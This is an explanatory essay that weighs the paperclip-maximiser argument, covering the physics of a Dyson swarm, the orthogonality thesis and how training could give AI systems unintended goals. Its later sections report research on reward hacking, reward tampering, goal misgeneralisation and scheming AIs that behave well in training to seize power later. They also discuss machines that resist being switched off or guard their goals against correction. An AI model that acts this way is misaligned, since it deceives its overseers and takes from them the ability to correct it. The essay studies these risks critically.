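|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10²¹ W | about 50 years |
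| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10²⁰ W | about 170 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ W | about 840 years |
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ W | about 13,000 years |

Iron and many rocks melt at around 2,000 K, so the lower rows are more realistic. With Armstrong and Sandberg's own division of the power, each duration could be up to nine times longer.

One of the two authors has since accepted that heat could slow mining concentrated in one place. He now favours very thin foils held up by sunlight, which would need so little material that the larger asteroids could supply it. Sunlight can support a perfect mirror of about 1.5 grams per square metre against the Sun's gravity. A full swarm of such mirrors at Mercury's distance would weigh about 6 × 10¹⁹ kg, roughly one five-thousandth of Mercury or 3% of the asteroid belt. Even if all of it came from Mercury, the planet could shed the heat from launching it in about four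 years at only 1,000 K. Real collectors would weigh more than bare mirrors, and nobody has shown how to make foil on this scale. Still, the heat objection rules out the 31-year dismantling of Mercury but not a swarm within decades.

Another critic argued that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics. Mirrors cannot make a target brighter than the surface of the Sun, so they could never put more than about 5 × 10²¹ W onto Mercury, far less than the plan needs. The same author replied that the collectors would convert sunlight into electricity or microwaves before sending the energy on. This removes the limit but produces extra waste heat at the collectors, where there is plenty of room to radiate it. The original paper mentions mirrors only for concentrating light on engines that would convert it.

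### Collisions

A finished swarm would contain an enormous number of objects moving at tens of kilometres per second. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates how long it would last if nobody steered it. For collectors on random orbits within a thick shell, the average time before one hits another is about

t = P / 2πF

where P is the time to orbit the Sun and F is the fraction of the sky that the swarm covers. With full coverage, this comes to about two months at the Earth's distance and two weeks at Mercury's. Destruction could come sooner still, because each crash produces fragments that smash other collectors. Lacki puts the characteristic time for this chain reaction at about two days for a full swarm at the Earth's distance.

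Arranging the collectors in belts doesn't reduce the collision rate once their orbits cross. They would hit each other at lower speeds, but they would also be packed into less space, and Lacki finds that the two effects cancel. Even orbits that start out separate would eventually cross, because the planets' gravity and the pressure of sunlight gradually change them.

Armstrong and Sandberg did not regard collisions as a major difficulty. They cited published orbit designs and noted that the collectors would have plenty of energy for small course corrections. Lacki's calculation does not contradict this, because he asks whether a swarm could outlast its builders, but it shows how little time there would be to repair a general failure of steering. Harry is more doubtful than Armstrong and Sandberg, and thinks that keeping a large swarm under control for very long periods may be infeasible.

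The swarm's long-term survival hardly matters for people on the Earth, because harvests would fail everywhere if it blocked most of the sunlight for a year or two before destroying itself. Frequent collisions would also make it harder to keep a gap open for sunlight to reach the Earth, so a swarm could shade the planet by accident even if its builders meant to spare it.

### Dark, hot or both

A swarm between the Earth and the Sun would block the light that plants use, but it wouldn't necessarily freeze the planet. Wright's later paper, *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), explains that a sphere that uses its energy locally, for instance for computing, must eventually radiate it away, and cannot store much because the stored energy would soon blow it apart. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would therefore emit the Sun's full power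 as infrared radiation. The Earth would be dark but receive about as much energy as before. It would get colder if the machines sent much of their power elsewhere, for example to launch probes.

If the swarm had a gap that let the usual sunlight reach the Earth, the surrounding collectors would add about as much energy again in infrared. The Earth would warm by fifty degrees or more unless the builders also pointed the collectors' radiators away from it.

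In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), the solar-energy researcher Ian Marius Peters studied how a sphere of solar panels would affect the Earth. He concluded that life could continue only if the sphere lay outside the Earth's orbit, because a smaller one would either get too hot to work well or block too much sunlight. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the panels would run at about 400 K, according to pv magazine.

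A sphere outside the Earth's orbit would not block sunlight from reaching the Earth, but its inner surface would radiate heat towards the planet from every direction. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, Peters found that a complete sphere of this kind would warm the Earth by 140 K, to an average of about 155 °C. Dyson's original sphere, at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would also have enclosed and heated the Earth.

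Peters's compromise is a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22% of the sky, turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 K, which Peters compares to the warming the world is already heading for. The project would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, about two-fifths of the mass of Mercury. Peters told pv magazine that a project of this size is, "at least today, absurd and comical", and his design is best read as a test of what physics allows.

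It shows that a civilisation could collect an immense amount of solar power without destroying the Earth. But this design gives up most of the Sun's output, and a machine that wanted as much energy as possible could spare people with a much smaller loss. Leaving a gap in an inner swarm would sacrifice less than 1% of the output, even with a crude design. The outer position also takes far more material. A sphere's area grows with the square of its radius, so enclosing the Sun at 2.13 astronomical units takes about thirty times the area needed at Mercury's distance. Cooler panels work better, which favours building farther out, but a builder short of material would prefer to stay close to the Sun, where the swarm shades the Earth.

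### Heating the Earth without leaving it

The same outcome could occur without any industry in space, because almost all the energy that people or machines use turns into heat. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ W. The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the other 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W, which is about 6,000 times as much as humanity uses. Energy use would match the absorbed sunlight after roughly 13 doublings.

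The resulting warming is easy to estimate. A planet's temperature settles where it radiates as much energy as it takes in, and the energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If industry adds heat H to absorbed sunlight A, an average surface temperature of T = 288 K (15 °C) rises by about

ΔT = T × [(1 + H/A)^¼ − 1]

| Industrial heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today | Warming |
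|---|---|---|
| 0.016% (today) | 0 | 0.01 K |
| 1% | 6 | 0.7 K |
| 10% | 9 | 7 K |
| 100% | 13 | 55 K |

If waste heat equalled 100% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, the average surface temperature would be about 70 °C, far too hot for people or crops. It would probably be higher still, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Today's industrial heat warms the planet much less than carbon dioxide does, which traps energy from sunlight rather than adding energy.

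How soon this could happen depends on how fast industry grows. At Dyson's 1% a year, energy use doubles every 70 years, and 13 doublings take about 900 years. Harry assumes a doubling time of one year for self-replicating construction drones on the dwarf planet Ceres. If industry on Earth grew at that rate, it would reach the 1% level in six years and the 100% level in thirteen. The growth would look harmless for the first five years, because even a 32-fold expansion warms the planet by less than half a degree.

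The calculation applies only to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the Earth, such as nuclear power or power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. Fusing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, from the oceans could supply 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W for about four million years, so fuel would not soon be a limit.

Overheating the Earth with waste heat from industry would take less engineering than building a Dyson swarm, because it would not require dismantling a planet, steering trillions of collectors or making billions of tonnes of foil. However, industry would have to keep growing on the Earth long after it had met every human need. An AI would have reasons to stop that growth or move it to space, since heat makes computers and engines less efficient and space has much more room for radiators. Companies already plan to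 put data centres in orbit, though not because the Earth is running out of room for heat. But electronics can work at temperatures that would end farming, so an AI could limit the heat to protect its machines and still leave the Earth much too hot for people.

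## Whether high intelligence would correct a worthless goal

A machine able to take Mercury apart would be a far better planner than any person. The argument's first premise is that such a machine could still have a worthless final goal. Many people find this hard to believe because they expect a mind that capable to notice that paperclips don't matter.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom named the premise and gave it its standard wording in 2012. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that "more or less" any goal can be combined with any degree of intelligence. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so an agent's position on one does not determine its position on the other.

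The phrase "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. An agent also has to connect a goal to its decisions before it counts as having that goal, and this may take some intelligence. An intelligent machine that urgently wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions rules out a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

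Bostrom's case depends on defining intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The same skill can serve opposite ends. For example, a chess program searches for moves that lead to high-scoring positions, and if a programmer reversed the scores, the same search would look for ways to lose.

Bostrom also draws support from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot motivate anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could come to believe that paperclips are worthless and carry on making them, unless it already wanted to do something worthwhile. Some philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom offers three ways a highly intelligent machine could still pursue a worthless goal if Hume was wrong. The machine might have a desire strong enough to override anything its beliefs moved it to do. It might become extremely intelligent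 without acquiring the kind of belief that motivates by itself. Or its makers might build a mind that has nothing like human beliefs and desires but still pursues a goal.

Another challenge comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational, which suggests that reason can rule out some final goals. Bostrom answers that the man could still be excellent at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. This definition makes the thesis easier to defend, but it leaves open whether anyone could build a mind that plans well enough to overpower humanity and still lacks the judgement missing in Parfit's man.

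### Why a machine would keep its goal

Bostrom argues that a machine with a worthless goal would usually have a reason to keep it. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser considers preserving ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by the number of paperclips that would result, because it has no other standard. It would make fewer paperclips if it pursued the new goal, so it keeps its present one. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. The argument applies only to final goals, since the machine will change an instrumental goal when it finds a better method.

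Bostrom lists some exceptions. A machine might change its final goal so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or because others have preferences about what its goals should be. It might have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. It might also discard part of a goal if storing it would take more resources than it is likely to be worth.

Häggström adds a case of blackmail. A stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Here too the maximiser judges the new goal by its old one, and it obeys because that way there will be more paperclips.

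In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument for goal preservation. They hold that an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. An agent that has abandoned a goal is therefore not irrational for failing to pursue it. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic adapts one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. On the paper's account, she is not irrational if she doesn't press it. The critic replies that she still wants a blue wall when she makes that decision, and the decision ensures that she won't get one.

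The disagreement is easier to see in symbols. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t. Let V_now measure its value by the agent's present goal, and V_t by whatever goal the agent has at time t. The agent could try to maximise either of two sums:

Σ V_now(s_t) or Σ V_t(s_t)

An agent that uses the first sum protects its goal, while one that uses the second would, as another participant in the discussion points out, want to give itself a very easy goal. A paperclip maximiser uses the first by definition, because its utility is the number of paperclips, not its own future success. Southan accepts that a superintelligence might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. Even if he is right that it could rationally abandon a goal, his argument doesn't show that the next goal would be any better for people.

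### Understanding and caring

The most common objection is that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would see that paperclips are pointless. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* examines a version of this objection, which holds that a machine smarter than people in every respect must have the common sense to understand why they asked for something.

A superintelligence would surely know what paperclips are for, and that nobody wanted a planet full of them. But it could know what people want without wanting the same thing. A fraudster may understand his victims better than their friends do, and use what he knows against them. MIRI made the same point about contraception, in a passage that Matthew Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. People who learn that sex is pleasurable because it led their ancestors to reproduce do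 not start to find contraceptives abhorrent or feel a duty to reproduce.

The objection works better against stories in which a machine tries to do what its makers meant and gets it wrong. A machine with that aim would use its intelligence to avoid misunderstandings, so a carelessly worded order would be much less dangerous. But its makers would have to give it that aim before it was intelligent enough to help them do so.

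### What language models change

The machines in the older stories often seem not to understand their instructions. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the example of the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse has a magic broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Today's language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, would usually understand that a full cauldron is enough.

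Barnett argues that OpenAI's GPT-4 should make MIRI more hopeful. He divides the problem into two tasks. Developers need a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can, and a machine that cares about that function. Barnett counts GPT-4 as progress on the first task because it gave sensible answers to ethical questions in a form that people could read and use, but he does not claim that it cares about human values. In a later note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky denies that he ever expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He says his point was about the complexity of what developers have to get a machine to want. Both could be right, because developers with a model that judges outcomes well would not have to write out human values by hand, but would still have to build a machine that acts on the judgements.

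The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking an AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the AI giving everyone tumours to speed up its medical trials. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, and asked whether it would do this. Its reply was no, because the purpose was to save lives and not to create unnecessary harm.

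This is good evidence that the model understood the request, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want. A machine that did want the fastest cure at any cost would also have a reason to say no, and Thorstad himself acknowledges that systems with misaligned goals may have incentives to deceive people. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study of how models handle decisions from science fiction, has a similar weakness. It argues that its results challenge the orthogonality thesis because general intelligence seems to bring common sense. But companies train their models to give acceptable answers, so the results cannot show that intelligence alone produced them.

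Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb values along with knowledge, because people who write about the world also express what they approve of. In his view, a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would look into machinery and materials. It would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

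Heylighen also doubts that any mind could keep its knowledge and values apart. Such a mind would face the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts matter to a decision. A pure paperclip maximiser that set out to remove every obstacle would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and every way of dealing with each. It would never finish planning.

Any intelligent machine needs a way to ignore most possibilities, but it can judge what is relevant without caring about right and wrong. A burglar also ignores irrelevant facts, and can often succeed with a rough plan. Training text also includes novels and histories full of villains, from which a model can learn how ruthless people think. Heylighen gives a reason to expect decent behaviour from a model that imitates ordinary writing, but he does not prove that every powerful mind must be decent.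 He warns that forcing a model to maximise a single measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes.

### Whether moral truth would help

Perhaps a superintelligence would discover that its goal was wrong, the way it might discover a law of physics. Häggström identifies three conditions for such a discovery to correct the goal. There must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent that knows them must be moved to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute all three.

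Häggström doubts that all three hold, but he concedes that they would undermine his answer to Lindenfors, which was that a machine that switched goals was never a paperclip maximiser. That answer assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of this kind, which the objection denies, so he admits to "a bit of circularity". Bostrom separately replies that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it needs to understand them.

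Moral truth also might not favour human survival. Häggström cites a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom considers what would follow if morality required creating as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a machine that obeyed this morality would have a strong reason to replace people with matter that produced it more efficiently. As a compromise, Bostrom proposed converting almost the whole accessible universe but setting aside a preserve, such as the Milky Way, for humans and other animals.

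Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea that machines that revise their own goals might settle on one of several stable goals. This lies between the two extremes, in which all such machines end up with the same goal or can keep any goal at all. Developers would then need to start a machine with a goal close enough to a good stable one.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn of AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about ethics and about its own goals. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the two premises are about different abilities, the conclusion does not follow.

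Müller and Cannon give the example of a hypothetical superintelligent machine that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose that it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They do not expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that the machine could realise the first two things but not the third.

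Häggström answers that the machine could consider any of these thoughts without accepting it. For example, the machine might consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, and a more intelligent machine would be less likely to believe it. If it means more suffering and less pleasure, the machine may accept the claim and still have no reason to care.

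Müller and Cannon's own comparison also supports the opposing view. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The general is more flexible, but she revises only an instrumental goal and still aims to win the war. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes reconsider even their deepest aims. This shows that general intelligence can go with such reflection, not that it must lead to a change of goal. They accept that they may be wrong, and that AI with only instrumental intelligence could still do great damage.

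### Learning what a paperclip is

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that programmers could not fully specify a goal such as "maximise paperclips" in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is. They would have to decide, for example, whether to count staples, C-clamps, clips 20 nanometres long, and clips that snap when anyone uses them. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, the machine has a reason to keep paper and people around.

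Learning a final goal raises a puzzle. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason looks like its real final goal. If it changes its goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen proposes that the machine could look for coherence among its possible goals, its beliefs and its plans without treating any of them as fixed. People do something similar when they work out what they want from life.

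He then argues that this search would lead the machine towards ethics. Software can copy and alter itself, so a machine would see no sharp difference between a future self and another agent that carries on its project. It would expect these successors to pursue its goals, and it would see itself as its designers' successor in the same way. The designers' purposes would therefore help settle what its own goal means. Those purposes are connected to other people's, and trying to make everyone's goals cohere is close to ethical reasoning.

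The backward step, from successors to designers, is the weakest. The machine may want its successors to share its goals without feeling bound by its designers' purposes, as MIRI's contraception example suggests. Petersen calls the step his own addition to ideas that Bostrom accepts. He also grants that a person could coherently want to maximise suffering, so he does not rely on coherence alone. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He makes an exception for a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making objects of a given alloy, shape and size. He writes that if a machine with that goal could become superintelligent, "we would still be in serious trouble."

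### From possible to likely

In *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2015) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not matter much even if it is true. He points out that the laws of thermodynamics allow a person's head to turn spontaneously into a robotic three-headed chicken, but nobody worries about it. He wants to know which goals very intelligent minds are likely to have in practice. He argues that people will build, teach and work with these minds rather than pick them at random from all the possible ones, and that this will influence what the minds become.

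He also doubts that a superintelligence would keep one goal for ever. A machine that could create any successor might outcompete one that had to pass on its own utility function. He prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's concept of "open-ended intelligence", in which intelligence is a process where a mind and its surroundings keep reorganising each other, rather than the pursuit of a fixed reward.

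If they are right, a machine would be unlikely to make paperclips forever. But its goal could change without becoming any better for people, and competition would favour whatever made a machine powerful. Goertzel thinks that self-modifying machines will probably drift away from the goals their makers gave them, and he partly agrees that their new goals will have little to do with human values. He disagrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky mainly about whether this would probably lead to human extinction.

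An EA Forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, rightly criticises people who defend the modest claim that a hostile AI is theoretically possible and then argue as if they had shown that one is likely. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with either a one-in-a-billion or a 99% chance that the first superintelligence has a worthless goal. Counting possible goals cannot settle which is closer, because developers do not choose goals at random. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) contains a more modest version of the thesis, that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. This is a reason not to rely on intelligence alone for safety, but it does not show how likely disaster is.

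Bostrom's 2012 paper makes one practical claim, that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. The orthogonality thesis does not support this claim, and Petersen's questions about staples and C-clamps give reason to doubt that even making paperclips is a simple goal. Developers now train their systems instead of writing goals into them, so a goal that is easy to write down may not be a likely result of training.

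## Whether training could produce such a goal

The developers of a current AI model choose the data it is trained on and which of its answers to reward. Its goals, if it has any, are a by-product of those choices. The argument's second premise, that training may well give a superintelligence a worthless goal, therefore depends on what training does to a model.

### How a model gets its dispositions

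A language model is a very large formula whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, the model reads part of a passage, usually written by people, and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, so the error is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The training program nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the error, then moves on to more text. The trained model can continue a recipe, a contract or a villain's speech. This stage does not reward the model for bringing about one state of the world rather than another.

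The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as answering a question or repairing a program, and each attempt earns a score, called the reward. The score may come from people, from another model that predicts people's ratings, or from an automatic test. In the simplest methods, the parameters θ then change by

Δθ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the task, y is what the model did, R is the reward, b is a typical reward for comparison and α sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction that makes y more likely given x. The step therefore makes y more likely if R is above b and less likely if R is below it.

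Some developers, including Anthropic, also write principles in ordinary language that describe how they want a model to behave. The model uses these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, or to judge which of two answers fits them better, and the developers train it on the results. An instruction to be honest looks more like a goal than a score does, but training on it still works only by changing the model's parameters.

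The reward function is the closest thing to a utility function, because it assigns numbers to outcomes. But it is part of the training setup, and the finished model runs without it. Any goals the model has are in its parameters, and nobody can yet reliably identify them there.

### Rewarding a proxy

A trained model can end up consistently doing the wrong thing in two ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, express this as a sum:

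bias = bias_spec + bias_mesa

The term bias_spec is the gap between what the developers intend and what training rewards, and bias_mesa is the gap between what training rewards and what the model does on average. They correspond roughly to the outer and inner readings of the paperclip story.

Developers create the first gap when they reward a proxy, something easy to measure that usually accompanies what they want. A company that wants working software might reward a model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model could pass by writing a general solution or by copying the expected answers into the program. Both earn the same reward, so training strengthens both.

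*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* documents this kind of failure in language models trained by reinforcement learning on four games, each with a deliberate loophole. The loopholes involved proxy measures, tampering with the reward, self-assessment, and compliance that depended on context. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to look for them.

A reward can also be wrong because people confuse means with ends. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will help them get it. For example, a hospital that wants fewer infections might reward a cleaning robot for using disinfectant. If the robot learned to value using disinfectant for its own sake, its goal would be nearly as pointless as making paperclips, even though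 the hospital was trying to prevent infections.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

A model can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is perfect. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was what the researchers wanted it to do. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, apparently because it had learned to move right.

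Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and they distinguish it from simple incompetence. The agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and its behaviour must look more like the pursuit of some goal than like the behaviour of a system without one. For a path τ through the game, they write the second condition as

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability of that path averaged over agents with many possible goals, and the right side is its probability averaged over policies that nobody has optimised for any goal.

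In another of their games, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and it earned a reward only for opening a chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, as if collecting keys were a goal in itself, although the spare keys were useless.

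The CoinRun failure was easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became far more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could also find them elsewhere. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that another algorithm learned the right goal by continuing to train in the altered levels without reward information.

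Varying the training levels works best when developers know what to vary. They could easily see that the coin had always been on the right, but a model that learns from a large part of the internet may rely on regularities that nobody has noticed. A little variety is also not always enough. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, the cheese was at first always in the top right corner. The researchers then placed it across a wider region around that corner, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

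These agents did nothing resembling long-term planning, so they provide little evidence about what a superintelligence would want. They do show that a system can keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing a goal that nobody chose. But even the CoinRun agent did not have a single goal, because the part that chose its actions had learned to move in a particular direction, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to value a particular location.

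### Counting the goals that fit

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the same thing will happen to much more capable systems. In an online supplement to their 2025 book, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks. Any of these would get the barn painted, so they would be indistinguishable in training, but a much more intelligent version of the AI would pursue them in very different ways.

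Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is an analogy with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left most of them with other aims. They point out that people don't line up to donate to sperm banks. They also asked people online whether they would pay a dollar to have a million children born who each carried one of the respondent's chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of having about 21,700 children. Only 51% of more than 1,500 respondents said yes, though Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously.

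*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique on the EA Forum, objects that such arguments rely on metaphors and offer no theory that data could refute. The analogy with evolution is also imperfect because developers, unlike evolution, can notice an unwanted habit and change the training. It does show that selecting for a result need not produce a mind that wants it, and the CoinRun experiment shows the same thing on a small scale, but neither shows how often this happens.

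Some writers argue that training will probably produce a goal the developers did not intend, because a great many goals would produce good behaviour in training and only a few of them are intended. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a version of this argument about "schemers", AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later. In this version, almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific set of motives. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

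Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. They give the example of a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 worked sums. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible totals, so the number of rules that fit all 992 examples is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

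Suppose a network is trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, using a small fraction of the possible sums as examples. The number of rules that fit those examples has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of these rules give wrong answers to almost all the other sums. If training picked a rule at random, the network would have one chance in 19,999 of getting a new sum right. In practice, networks trained this way do learn to add.

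Networks can learn solutions that work only on their training examples. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks scored almost perfectly in training but did little better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training, starting from the same kind of network, reached 98.5% on new examples, even though many bad solutions were close by.

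Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to assume that every possibility is equally likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, illustrates the problem with a geometry puzzle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you pick two random endpoints, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius as the chord's midpoint, and 1/4 if you pick a random point anywhere in the circle as the midpoint. The question has no answer until you specify how to choose the chord. Similarly, we can infer little from the share of possible goals that are dangerous until we know how likely training is to produce each one.

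In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes defends a more careful kind of counting. Simple rules can be written into a network in more ways than complicated ones, so a careful count gives them more weight and predicts that networks will learn addition. But he argues that this is no reassurance about a system clever enough to understand its own training. Such a system would have reason to give the right answers for the time being whatever its goal, so every goal would fit the training data equally well. Byrnes concedes that this kind of scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents, and he is unsure how well it describes today's best language models.

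Belrose and Pope think that a model learns many habits suited to different situations, some of which people describe as goals, rather than having a separate slot for its goal. They argue that even a system with an explicit internal target might not pursue it in the world. Their example is a hospital planner that generates many possible plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it searched through vastly more plans, they argue, it would find ones that fooled the second program, such as cleaning an operating theatre for ever without operating on anyone, rather than start blackmailing the hospital into cancelling operations. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

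Belrose and Pope are right that a count alone cannot show that disaster is likely. But their figure of 0.1% is much too confident. The network that learned addition had an easier test than a superintelligence would, because its new sums were of the same kind as the ones it had practised on. The CoinRun agent also did well on new levels of the familiar kind, but it failed when the coin was moved. A superintelligence would face choices unlike anything in its training, including whether to take power, and Belrose and Pope themselves call behaviour in unfamiliar situations a major open question. Their hospital planner only ranks plans that another system proposes, whereas a model trained on long tasks is rewarded for changing things in the world, which gives it more opportunity to learn to pursue goals there.

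Counting possible goals also does little to show that a single-minded maximiser is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the barn-painting AI to end up with "a whole plethora of preferences", and they need a further argument that this mixture would become deadly as the AI grew more intelligent. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers many kinds of goals future AIs might have and tries to assign them probabilities. He stresses his uncertainty and says he picked one possibility because he needed one for a scenario.

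### Whether the model would want reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a model trained with reward will not necessarily want reward. In the update formula, the reward R controls how much the parameters change after an attempt. It strengthens whatever computation produced the attempt, and that computation need not represent reward at all. A child who gets sweets for practising the piano may come to love sweets, music or praise, or may just get into the habit of practising.

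Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses reward over success at the rewarded task when it can have only one. If a developer rewards an AI for eating pizza, for example, a reward optimiser that could have only the reward or the pizza would choose the reward. A model that copies test answers into its program is not necessarily a reward optimiser, since it may be looking for an easy way to pass without caring about the resulting score. Turner later limited his argument to methods that, like the formula above, adjust behaviour directly rather than having the system plan with a model of future rewards.

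Language models complicate his argument. They are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. The evidence so far is mixed. When Anthropic researchers tried to lead a model step by step from small forms of cheating to rewriting its own reward function, it rewrote the function in far fewer than one trial in a hundred. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motivations that resemble reward-seeking. It also describes closely related motives, such as wanting each action to be reinforced, or wanting to be deployed regardless of reward.

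A reward optimiser would be dangerous in different ways from a paperclip maximiser. The classic reward optimiser aims for a high reward on its current task, so it has no obvious reason to build factories across the galaxy after the task ends. It might still cheat, deceive people or take over the computer that records its reward. Turner's argument counts against the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition, but it does not rule them out or establish what other goals training might produce.

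### Coherent goals or a hot mess

A paperclip maximiser makes the same choice every time, because every plan serves one goal. If more capable models were becoming more like this, then when they failed they should fail consistently. Hägele and colleagues tested whether they do. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C. A model that always answers B has high bias and no variance, while one that answers A, then D, then B has high variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when all mistakes are consistent, to 1, when all are inconsistent.

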